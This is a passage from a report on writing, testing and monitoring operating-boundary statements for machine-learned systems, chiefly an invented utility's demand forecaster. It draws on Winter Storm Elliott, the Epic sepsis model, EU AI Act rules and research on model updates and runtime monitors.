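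*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that system-level ODD boundaries do not always match the boundaries of the data that matter to the model. An operator thinks of "a winter storm", while the model receives a temperature, a wind speed and a day of the week, each of which might be ordinary on its own. Someone has to translate the operator's description into the model's inputs and back, and check that nothing is lost.

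*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) starts from the parameters that define the ODD and the kinds of data the model may meet in operation. It contrasts this approach with the practice for self-driving cars, where engineers build an ODD from scenarios. The data-centred approach fits a load forecaster better because the forecaster's inputs are already columns of numbers. Scenarios are still a good way to find what the columns omit, and asking in November 2022 about a blizzard on Christmas Eve might have revealed such a gap.

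EASA is still developing its rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in notice NPA 2025-07, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would carry them into the rules for each area of aviation. A 2026 EASA discussion paper asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center, argues that developers have no further guidance on defining these domains, and so proposes a method.

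A utility should probably use ISO's hierarchy as a checklist of conditions and, like EASA, require evidence that the test data cover the domain.

### Values in range, combination never seen

Most boundary statements list a separate range for each variable. A day can satisfy every range and still be unlike anything in the records.

Suppose the forecaster's engineers describe each hour with five variables: temperature, time of day, type of day, wind speed, and the change in temperature since the same hour yesterday. They divide each variable into four bands, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, an average of about 43 per combination. But common conditions, such as mild weekday afternoons with a light breeze, would fill some combinations with thousands of hours, while many others would stay empty.

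Suppose five years of records include 300 hours below -5 °C. About a quarter of all hours are in the morning band, and about 10 days in 365 are public holidays. If temperature, time of day and holidays were unrelated, one would expect 300 × ¼ × 10/365, or about two, cold holiday morning hours in the records. Any such hours would probably come from the same morning. Adding strong wind and a sudden fall in temperature would leave almost none, even though each of the five values is well within range on its own.

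*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) measures such gaps in data for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system's state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the seconds left until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows, an average of about ten per remaining combination, but covered only 6,455 of those combinations, or 3.36%.

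The researchers then removed combinations that could not matter. With only a few seconds left, an aircraft far above or below cannot become a threat, because the altitude gap cannot close fast enough. The greatest altitude difference that still matters is 100 feet, which they count as a near-collision, plus the distance the aircraft can climb or descend in the remaining time, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet. At 3,200 feet a minute, that comes to about 630 feet with 10 seconds left. They also removed cases where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The researchers therefore considered more than two-thirds of the combinations in the data irrelevant.

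The data were not collected with coverage in mind, so the low coverage figure should not be read as a judgment of VerticalCAS. The example does show that a dataset can have many rows and still have low coverage. It also assumes that the other aircraft is in level flight, and a boundary statement would have to include that assumption.

The method has a fixed order, and most of it carries over to the forecaster:

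- **Group related variables.** The engineers might merge temperature and wind into a single wind-chill figure, after checking that this does not hide a difference that matters.
- **Work out how the variables depend on one another.** Some relationships follow from physics or arithmetic. Engineers have to estimate others from data.
- **Remove what cannot happen.** An hour above 30 °C after a fall of more than 10 °C would mean that yesterday was above 40 °C, outside the records. The mirror case is an hour below -5 °C after a rise of more than 10 °C. Each rules out 64 combinations, leaving 896.
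- **Divide what remains into bins,** using finer ones where small differences matter more. A bin that is too wide can hide a gap: "below -5 °C" looks covered even if every hour in it was at -6 °C.
- **List the empty combinations,** fill them if possible, and count again.

Stefani and colleagues also allow engineers to drop combinations that are merely improbable, if the certifying authority agrees. That would be a serious mistake for a load forecaster, because it would exclude conditions like those during Elliott, when a cold, windy holiday followed a sudden fall in temperature.

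The last step is also harder for a utility. An aviation engineer can run an empty combination as a simulated encounter, but nobody can simulate with much confidence how a million households would behave in a blizzard on Christmas Eve. The utility could borrow records from a neighbouring utility with colder winters, although those customers may heat their homes differently. Otherwise, it should put the empty combinations outside the boundary.

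Coverage is also a weak requirement. In the VerticalCAS study, a single data point is enough to count a combination as covered, and Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that someone tested the region, not that the model works there.

### What sixty cold hours can prove

The third step is to set limits from test results. The forecaster's engineers first need to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose the utility can cover a shortfall of 500 MW at short notice. The engineers then define a large miss as an error of more than 500 MW. In the year of data they held back for testing, 60 hours were colder than -5 °C, and none had a large miss.

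A forecaster with a fairly high miss rate could also have produced this result. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of 60 hours without a miss would be 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. At 5% it would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of hours without a miss gives approximately the same limit, in this case 3/60, or 5%.

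To show that the rate is below 1%, the engineers would need 299 hours without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is the first power of 0.99 below 0.05. If they found one miss, they would need about 473 hours in total. Showing this separately for each of the 1,024 combinations would take about 306,000 hours, or 35 years, even if every combination occurred equally often. In practice, engineers have to pool neighbouring combinations and assume that the model behaves similarly across them. The statement should disclose that assumption because it is a judgement.

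These figures also assume that the hours are independent, but hours in the same cold spell are not. If the forecaster performs well at 03:00 on a freezing night, it will probably perform well at 04:00 too, so the second hour adds little evidence. Suppose the 60 hours came from four cold spells of 15 hours each. In the extreme case where all the hours in a spell succeed or fail together, the utility effectively has four observations, and the test rules out only miss rates above 53%.

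The truth is somewhere in between. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of hours by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where m is the number of hours in each spell and ρ is the correlation between them. With 15 hours and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 8, so the 60 hours count as about 7.5 independent ones, enough to rule out only miss rates above about 33%. The engineers could repeat the test with each of the five years held back in turn. That might give 300 cold hours, but they would count as fewer than 40 independent ones and would rule out only miss rates above about 8%. Showing a rate below 1% would require about 2,400 cold hours, or 40 winters.

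The same caution applies to the 64 forecasts from Elliott. They all came from one storm, and all eight authorities were in its path, so they amount to far fewer than 64 independent tests. They are strong evidence that something went wrong in that storm but a poor basis for estimating how often such errors occur.

Engineers can also spoil the test by accident. If they see in the results that the misses start at -6 °C and then set the limit at -5 °C, the record inside the limit is clean partly because they chose the limit to exclude the misses. They should choose the limit with one set of hours and check it on another.

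Stating a limit without test evidence can do harm, because people plan around it. FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) found that nearly 80% of the outages, reduced output and failed starts that power station owners attributed to freezing happened at temperatures above the unit's documented minimum operating temperature. PJM had collected minimum temperatures from generators before the storm and took them into account when it forecast a large surplus.

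### Wide or narrow, exact or memorable

The utility must now choose a cold limit. Suppose the test year contained 60 hours below -5 °C and 400 below 0 °C. The last column of this table assumes the hours are independent and none contains a large miss, so the real evidence is weaker in every row.

| Lower limit | Hours a year outside it | Test hours in the coldest 5 °C inside it | Miss rate the test can rule out there |
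|---|---|---|---|
| -10 °C | 0 | 60 | Above 4.9% |
| -5 °C | 60 | 340 | Above 0.9% |
| 0 °C | 400 | 1,200 | Above 0.25% |

If the limit were -10 °C, operators could almost always use the forecaster, but the utility could promise very little about the coldest hours. Raising it to 0 °C would let the utility promise a lot, but operators would then cross the boundary on most frosty nights. They would soon learn that nothing goes wrong when they do, and would have reason to ignore a crossing that matters. A limit around -5 °C seems a reasonable compromise. If the same analysis gives 35 °C on the hot side, the 3 °C margin for the weather forecast moves the two limits to -2 °C and 32 °C. The zone in which operators approve the dispatch program's plans should also begin at those temperatures.

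The compromise depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The utility can set a narrow boundary if extra reserve is cheap, but when the fallback is poor, a narrow boundary just moves more hours to a worse method.

The most exact boundary the engineers could write is a list of all the well-tested combinations, possibly hundreds of lines long. Software could check it, but no operator could remember it, and experiments suggest that people work better with simple error boundaries than with complicated ones. A short rule, however, will inevitably admit some untested combinations or exclude some that are fine.

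For example, the engineers might find that the forecaster does well on mild holidays and that its record is thin only on cold or hot ones. The exact rule would exclude holidays colder than 5 °C or hotter than 28 °C, perhaps 120 hours a year. The memorable rule would exclude all public holidays and the weekends attached to them, about 480 hours. The forecaster would probably have been right in the extra 360 hours. Excluding them still seems reasonable, because an operator can apply the memorable rule without looking it up at 05:00, and a needless switch to the fallback only uses some reserve, while a missed one could interrupt customers' supply. If the memorable rule excluded many more hours, the exact rule would be better.

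### Promising accuracy and naming the fallback

Most forecasters quote their average error as the mean absolute percentage error, which they calculate by dividing the size of each error by the actual demand and averaging the results. In an S&P Global article, energy consultant Alison Silverstein called this measure "wholly inappropriate" for judging forecasts of this kind, because "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

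The mean forecast error affects what the utility spends on fuel all year, but the operator also needs to know how often the forecast will be wrong by more than the utility can cover. Suppose the boundary excludes 900 hours of the test year, leaving 7,860 inside. Of these, 40 had large misses, a rate of 0.5%, and they fell into 12 separate episodes. Counting episodes instead of hours, to allow for correlation, gives an upper limit of roughly 0.8% on the rate. The utility can therefore defend a promise of no more than one large miss in 100 hours, but not the one in 200 that the raw rate suggests.

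The engineers should also test the fallback, because an older statistical method may be just as wrong at 41 °C, in which case switching to it achieves nothing. They should run it on the 900 excluded hours and compare its errors with the model's. A simpler fallback might be an "adder", an amount added to the forecast to allow for error. Two authorities, Louisville Gas and Electric/Kentucky Utilities and Santee Cooper, used adders during Elliott, and FERC and NERC found that these two had the lowest average errors for 24 December. This is weak evidence that adders work in general, because nearly all forecasts were too low that weekend and any addition would have helped. On a warm holiday an adder could make the forecast worse, but the result would usually be no worse than some unnecessary reserve.

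The forecast errors from the storm can also be used to set the size of the addition. They averaged nearly 10% over the two days, or about 1,000 MW for a utility with a 10,000 MW peak. That power has to be available when the boundary is crossed. Several authorities in Elliott's path had planned to import electricity in an emergency, but most of their neighbours were short at the same time. A fallback is unreliable if it depends on the same weather as the forecaster.

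### A vague statement and a usable one

A utility might receive a boundary statement like this invented one:

> The forecaster is highly accurate under normal operating conditions. Its performance may vary during extreme weather or unusual events. Operators should stay alert and use professional judgement.

The statement is true, but it doesn't help an operator decide anything. An operator can't tell from it whether 34 °C counts as extreme, or whether the Saturday after a Friday holiday counts as unusual. It also gives no figure for accuracy, so no result could prove it wrong. One way to test any boundary statement is to give it to several operators with the same ten weather forecasts and ask on which days they would stop relying on the system. If their answers differ, the statement is too vague.

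Here is a one-page statement for the same forecaster, using the invented utility's figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **System** | Hourly demand forecaster, version 3.2. It learned from five years of utility-wide records. |
| **Use it for** | Total demand across the utility in each of the next 24 hours. |
| **Do not use it for** | Demand at a single substation, or anything more than 24 hours ahead. |
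| **Permitted actions** | It may post forecasts on the operator's screen and send them to the dispatch program. It may not start, stop or switch equipment. |
| **Inside the boundary if all four are true** | 1. The forecast temperature stays between -2 and 32 °C.<br>2. It stays within 10 °C of the same hour on the previous day.<br>3. The day is not a public holiday or part of a weekend attached to one.<br>4. New customers since the last training add up to less than 100 MW. |
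| **Accuracy inside** | An error above 500 MW in no more than 1 hour in 100. |
| **Evidence** | One year of data held back from training: 7,860 hours inside the boundary, with 40 errors above 500 MW in 12 episodes. |
| **Accuracy outside** | No promise. After a sudden fall in temperature, expect the forecast to be too low. Do not assume that a holiday will reduce demand in severe cold. |
| **When to check** | At 18:00 for the following day, and again at 10:00, while there is still time to start the spare steam unit before the evening peak. The connections desk reports new customers. |
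| **Fallback** | Use the older statistical forecast and hold 1,000 MW of extra reserve from the utility's own plant. The operator approves the dispatch program's hourly plans, and dispatches by hand below -10 °C or above 38 °C. |
| **Expected use of fallback** | About 900 hours a year. |
| **Owner and review** | The load-forecasting engineer on call. Retest every autumn, after any retraining, and whenever condition 4 fails. |

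The four conditions are short enough to fit on a card beside the screen. The entries on evidence and expected use are mainly for whoever approves the statement, who needs to know how much testing supports the promise and how often operators will have to work without it.

An operator with this page could have seen from the weather forecast, before the cold arrived, that a storm like Elliott would break the first three conditions. That isn't an independent test of the statement, because its conditions were chosen with Elliott in mind. A fairer test would apply the statement to earlier storms, or to another utility's records, and count the large misses on days when all four conditions held.

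## Getting the boundary from a vendor or an in-house team, and keeping it current

The utility's engineers could fill in that one-page statement because they had five years of records and a year of test hours. A utility that buys the same forecaster usually doesn't have this evidence. The vendor holds the training data and test results, and the buyer learns only what the vendor chooses or is obliged to disclose.

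An in-house team has all the evidence but may never write it down. For example, one engineer may know that the forecaster is less accurate on cold holidays and quietly correct its output. The control room would then discover the problem in the first winter after that engineer leaves. The people who built the forecaster often also decide whether it is good enough, and they tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

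Many projects combine vendor and in-house work. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners tell operators of critical infrastructure to weigh buying a finished AI system, building one, or having a vendor adapt its system to the operator's needs. When a vendor adapts its system, the vendor knows the original model and the utility knows its own grid, but neither has tested the combination unless the contract requires one of them to. A utility can also acquire AI without deciding to, because some industrial devices now come with it built in. Buyers should therefore ask whether each new control-room product contains a machine-learned part and which outputs depend on it.

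### What to ask, and what counts as an answer

In its November 2024 paper, NERC asks vendors to be open about faults and honest in their marketing. Few vendors would disagree, so the buyer has to turn both requests into something it can check. For example, a claim of "98% accuracy" might mean an average error of 2% over a year, which can hide large errors. The buyer can check the claim once the vendor says which customers, period and measure of error it refers to.

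These questions apply equally to an in-house team, provided that somebody outside the team asks them:

| Question | Evidence that should back the answer |
|---|---|
| What did the model learn from, and what was rare or missing? | The number of hours in each band of temperature, season and type of day, as well as the extremes |
| Where does it make its largest errors? | The dates and conditions of the 20 worst misses |
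| Who tested it, and on whose data? | Results from a customer whose records the developers did not use, and a contact there |
| What happens when an input is missing or out of range? | A demonstration |
| What has gone wrong in use? | A log of faults, with the notices that users received |
| What can change without our agreement? | A history of past releases, and a list of parts that run on the vendor's servers |
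| How do we switch it off? | A demonstration in which the fallback takes over |

A vendor may refuse to answer the first question because its training data are a trade secret or belong to other customers. The buyer can still reasonably insist on counts of hours by condition, because these reveal very little about the data. If the vendor still refuses, the buyer can set the boundary only around conditions it has tested itself. That boundary will probably be narrower than the vendor implies in its brochure, and the price should reflect the difference.

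The joint guidance lists what operators should demand from vendors. Contracts should require the vendor to give explicit details of AI features. The vendor should say how it has embedded AI in the product, where the models run, who supplied them, and whether the product can work on the operator's premises without a constant internet connection. A data policy should state whether the vendor may train models on the operator's data. The operator should be able to disable AI features under conditions the contract specifies.

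A duty to notify is the most useful item for keeping a boundary current. Suppliers of industrial software already disclose security vulnerabilities, and CISA and its partners want AI vendors also to disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An ordinary vulnerability policy would not cover a forecaster that runs 1,200 MW low after a sudden frost, because the forecaster has no security flaw. If one utility saw that error in November, a notice would let another utility tighten its limits before a similar frost in January. A contract could require notice within two working days, stating the versions affected, the conditions and the direction of the error.

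The contract should also spell out the right to disable a feature. If the dispatch program reads the forecaster's output, switching off the forecaster might stop the dispatch program or, worse, leave it running on the last forecast it received. The utility should practise disabling the AI, and the contract should say that doing so does not end the vendor's support for the rest of the product.

### The Epic sepsis model

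A vendor can report honest figures that don't hold at the buyer's site. The best-known example is a program from Epic, whose record software many large US hospitals use. The program predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's electronic record, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

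*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the program would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total.

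Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the program. This is a fair point about the alerts, since a different threshold would have traded missed cases against false alarms. But changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC, which does not depend on it. Part of the gap may instead come from different definitions of sepsis, because Epic's developers had identified it from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The result comes from a single hospital and does not establish how the program performed elsewhere, but it does show that a hospital could not learn its own AUC from the vendor's documentation.

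A later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found a further problem. On scores produced before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the program did about as well as guessing. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they had ordered, and a warning is of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

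The figure of 0.63 describes a version of the program that Epic has since replaced. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that a new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients should help with the mismatch between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, with limits that only a local test can find.

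### A local acceptance test

Suppose the utility is buying its forecaster. Before signing, it withholds its most recent year of demand records from the vendor, which may train on the earlier years. The vendor then freezes one version of the forecaster and runs it on the withheld year while the utility's staff watch.

The utility needs to supply the weather forecasts that were available when each prediction was due, not the temperatures recorded later. Testing on recorded temperatures would make the forecaster look better than it can be in use, much as the sepsis program looked better when its test included scores from after treatment began. Utilities that don't archive weather forecasts should start before they look for a vendor.

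The pass mark needs to be in writing before anyone sees the results. Suppose the vendor promises large misses (above 500 MW) in no more than 1 hour in 100 inside the boundary. The test year has 7,860 such hours, and the forecaster has large misses in 190 of them, or 2.4%. Of those misses, 130 fall in the 700 hours colder than 3 °C. The utility could reject the forecaster, or it could accept it with a lower limit of 3 °C, since the other 60 misses in 7,160 hours come to about 0.8%. It would then have to confirm the new limit on other hours, because it chose the limit by looking at these. The utility should also run its existing method on the same year. If that method has large misses in 0.7% of the same 7,160 hours, the utility has little reason to buy the forecaster.

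Next, the utility's staff try inputs that should cause problems: a forecast of 41 °C, a missing temperature, a sensor stuck at 20 °C for six hours, and the night when the clocks change. They record whether the program returns a warning, a blank or an ordinary-looking number. An ordinary-looking number is the dangerous result, and a buyer that gets one will have to build its own input checks.

Finally, the forecaster runs live beside the existing method for a month or two, without anyone acting on its output. This reveals faults that a test on old records can't, such as a data feed that arrives ten minutes late. The test on a year of records is still needed, because a trial in April and May includes no frost or heatwave. CISA and its partners recommend a similar order, starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic systems outside production, and entering production only after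 enough testing on those systems.

The same test works for an in-house forecaster if someone other than its developers holds the test year's data and marks the results. A large utility might use its internal audit staff, and a small one could exchange this work with a neighbouring utility. As with a vendor, the control room should make the final decision on acceptance, because its operators will have to work within the limits.

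### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to a legal duty to state an operating boundary. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. Three of its articles matter here:

- **Article 13** requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy a user can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.
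- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 26** requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

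A utility that builds its own high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer. The Act would therefore require an in-house team to write down what it knows. It is less certain that the Act would cover the invented utility's programs. The dispatch program, which operates equipment, seems more likely to count as a safety component than a forecaster that only displays figures.

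None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A utility that buys a forecaster in 2027 may therefore never receive Article 13 instructions for it, and would do well to ask for them in the contract.

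In the United States, the joint guidance for critical infrastructure is voluntary. Hospitals have had more legal support, but they are about to lose part of it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record software. Its HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to disclose a predictive tool's intended use, known risks and inappropriate uses, and how they maintain it, as Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised the rule. Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 such items, called source attributes or, informally, an AI model card.

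In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the card as part of a wider deregulation, and in October 2026 it finalised that change. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule, HTI-5, as significantly scaled back. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from 28 December 2026 developers will no longer have to provide the 31 attributes or apply risk management to their predictive tools.

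The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still reviews AI that counts as a medical device. According to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools inside health records do not count as medical devices, so the only federal minimum left for them is a rule against discrimination.

### Whether anyone reads the documentation

ONC objected that clinicians rarely opened the card during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC wrote in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that its wider aim was to give developers more time for what providers need and to bring more competitors into the market.

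Most commenters who addressed the card opposed removing it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. Some commenters argued that ONC was counting the wrong readers, because the people who need the card are the hospital governance, procurement and safety teams that decide whether to turn a tool on.

This seems the stronger argument. A nurse at 03:00 does not need 31 attributes, nor does an operator in the middle of a heatwave need a description of the training data. But a committee reads the card once, before purchase, so how often clinicians open it is a poor measure of its usefulness to the committee. The label can also give vendors a reason to validate their tools, because they have to state how they did so.

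The burden of the cards is real, but its size is unclear. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule, including the 14 criteria it removes, and is not an estimate of what the cards cost. Dropping the card requirement also shifts some of the work to hospitals. A vendor could write one card for all its customers, but now each hospital has to ask for the information in its own contract, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

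Defenders of the card also lack evidence that it helped committees choose better tools, even if committees are the right readers for it, and the rule was in force for barely two years. A card for the original sepsis program might well have listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and the three health systems it was based on. A careful committee would have noticed that its own hospital wasn't in any of them, but it would still have needed a local test to learn how the program would perform there.

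Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to keep their own record of alerts that staff override and outputs that they reverse. To show why such records are useful, it cites a pilot in which Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in those 22 cases, because its designers may have meant it to pass doubtful cases to people. But a hospital or utility that keeps a log like this can see where its staff and its AI disagree, which it could not learn from a vendor's documents.

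### Why an update can move the boundary

A boundary statement describes one version of a model. When engineers retrain a forecaster, they adjust the whole model to reduce its total error, not just its forecasts for the hours it got wrong. The new version can improve on 2,000 summer afternoons and get worse on a few winter mornings.

The evidence behind the limits changes too. Suppose the forecaster is always trained on the latest five years, and 180 of its 300 hours below -5 °C came from a single harsh winter. Those hours drop out once that winter is more than five years back. If the newest winter adds only 20, the next version will be trained on 140 cold hours, less than half the earlier number, but the statement beside the screen will still give the same limits. Most of the eight balancing authorities examined after Winter Storm Elliott trained their forecasters on three years of history.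 Any that still do lost that storm from their training data at the end of 2025.

When a model is updated, operators also lose the benefit of knowing where the old version fails. Suppose version A has 40 large misses a year, all on public holidays, and the operators know this and correct every one. Version B has only 20, but they fall on mild, windy evenings when nobody expects them, so the number that get past the operators rises from 0 to 20.

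Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants in an online game judged whether objects were defective with the help of an AI, and could either accept its recommendation or work out the answer themselves. Over many rounds they learned which kinds of object it got wrong. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The team's results improved when the new AI was also right wherever the old one had been, but got worse when it made new kinds of error, even though the AI itself was better. A utility can't estimate from an artificial game how large the loss would be in a control room, where operators have other sources of information and more at stake. But the same effect is plausible there, since it requires only that people rely on what they have learned.

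Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining causes the problem. They define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. On three real datasets, about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, models retrained on more data were more accurate but got many cases wrong that their predecessors had got right. The researchers' remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective:

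total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model get more of the cases right that the old model got right, but usually lowers its overall accuracy. An in-house team can set λ itself. A buyer can at least ask its vendor for a list of the errors the new model makes that the old one didn't.

That list is more informative than the compatibility score when errors are rare. Suppose version 3.2 of the utility's forecaster has 40 large misses in 7,860 hours, and version 3.3 has 30, of which 25 are in hours that version 3.2 got right. The compatibility score is 7,795/7,820, or 99.7%, even though 25 of the 30 misses are now in hours when operators have no reason to expect one.

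### A procedure for changes

The utility should treat each new version as a new system until a test shows otherwise, whether the change comes from a vendor or from the next room. Four steps should be enough:

1. **Give every version a number.** Any change that can alter the output gets a new one, including new training data, a different weather supplier or a change to how the program fills in missing values. The number appears on the operator's screen. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers must agree not to change it without notice.
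2. **Retest it.** Engineers run the old and new versions on the same hours, list the new large misses and look for what they have in common. Neither version may have learned from those hours. This is easy to get wrong, because last year's test hours are often this year's training data.
3. **Revise the statement.** The limits may move in either direction. If nothing has moved, the engineers still enter the new version number and the date of the test, so that nobody has to wonder whether the page is out of date.
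4. **Tell the operators before the switch.** The notice should describe the change in behaviour in a sentence or two, for example: "Version 3.3 is better on holidays. On mild, windy evenings it now tends to forecast too low." An operator can use that, unlike a notice of "improved accuracy and stability".

Regulators have begun to plan for updates in a similar way. The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The AI Act likewise calls for providers to list any planned changes in their instructions. But under its grace period, a significant change of design brings an older system under the rules, so some vendors may put off improvements that would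 have made the system safer.

The procedure also limits how often a model can change, because nobody can retest a forecaster by hand if it retrains every night. The utility could automate the test and block any version that fails, but the operators would still face a model whose behaviour changes from week to week. Retraining every few months seems a better default, preferably in spring or autumn so that operators don't first use a new version in a heatwave. The model would then take longer to adjust to a change such as the new data centre, and until it did, operators would have to rely on the boundary statement's limit on new customers.

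Sometimes an update is needed before spring. If the vendor gives notice in July that the current version under-forecasts on very humid evenings, the utility can add those evenings to the conditions outside the boundary and use the fallback on them until the replacement passes its tests. The utility then avoids both relying on the current version where it has a known fault and switching to a replacement it has not tested.

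## Detecting when the system has left its boundary

Adding very humid evenings to the boundary statement helps only if somebody notices that tonight will be one. Under the invented utility's statement, the operator is already supposed to check four conditions at 18:00 and again at 10:00. Two of them, the temperature and its change since the day before, apply to each of the next 24 hours, which makes about 100 comparisons a day. On most days every one would pass. An operator dealing with a failed generator at 10:00 will probably skip them, and that is also when a bad forecast could do the most harm.

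Software called a runtime monitor can make the same comparisons every few minutes. It watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or results while the system runs and raises an alarm at signs that the system has left its boundary. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), such monitoring has to catch both single inputs unlike the training data ("out of distribution") and shifts in the data as a whole.

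A shift in how often certain conditions occur can do harm even if every hour stays inside the boundary. Suppose the forecaster has a large miss in 2% of hours between 28 and 32 °C, and the number of such hours rises from 100 a year to 500. Large misses in that band then rise from 2 a year to 10. The National Academies explain that machine learning tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system that was trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then moved to a hospital with a different mix of patients.

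Five kinds of check are available, and each has its own blind spot:

| Check | What it compares | When it can warn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Each input with its written limit | Before the forecast | Odd combinations, and conditions nobody listed |
| Distance from the training data | All the inputs together with the most similar past hours | Before the forecast | Changes outside the inputs, and errors on familiar hours |
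| The model's own confidence | The stated uncertainty with a maximum | With the forecast | Errors that come with high confidence |
| A simpler model | Two forecasts of the same hour | With the forecast | Errors that both models make |
| Recent errors | Past forecasts with actual demand | After the errors begin | Sudden events, until it may be too late |

### Range checks

A range check implements the written boundary in code. If the forecast temperature for any hour is above 32 °C, the monitor raises an alarm and names the condition. The rule is easy to test and to explain to an operator.

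The check must also confirm that the readings are sound. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), which explains a standard for real-time monitoring of the grid, lists data problems that a control room's procedures may cover. These include values outside a set range, readings that have not changed within a set time, and measurements that someone has overwritten by hand. A sensor stuck at 20 °C for six hours would satisfy the temperature limit but fail the test for stale data.

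A range check cannot detect a change in a condition that the data don't record. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes an experiment with an AI system that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft lands. The range check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with stated limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10°. The stated domain also requires clear daylight, but the range check cannot test for this because the data contain no record of the weather. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the range check could not detect the change.

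The researchers also ran the check on the training images and found that only 7,868 of 12,212, or 64%, were inside the limits. They removed the rest before training. A utility could easily run the same check on its records to find out whether the boundary statement and the model cover the same conditions.

### Distance from the training data

A distance check uses all the inputs together, so it can catch an unusual combination that passes the range checks. Suppose the forecast for 08:00 tomorrow is 0 °C, 9 °C colder than the same hour today, with a 60 km/h wind. These conditions are within every written limit, but the most similar hour in the records was 3 °C warmer, had 25 km/h less wind, and had a 6 °C smaller temperature drop from the day before.

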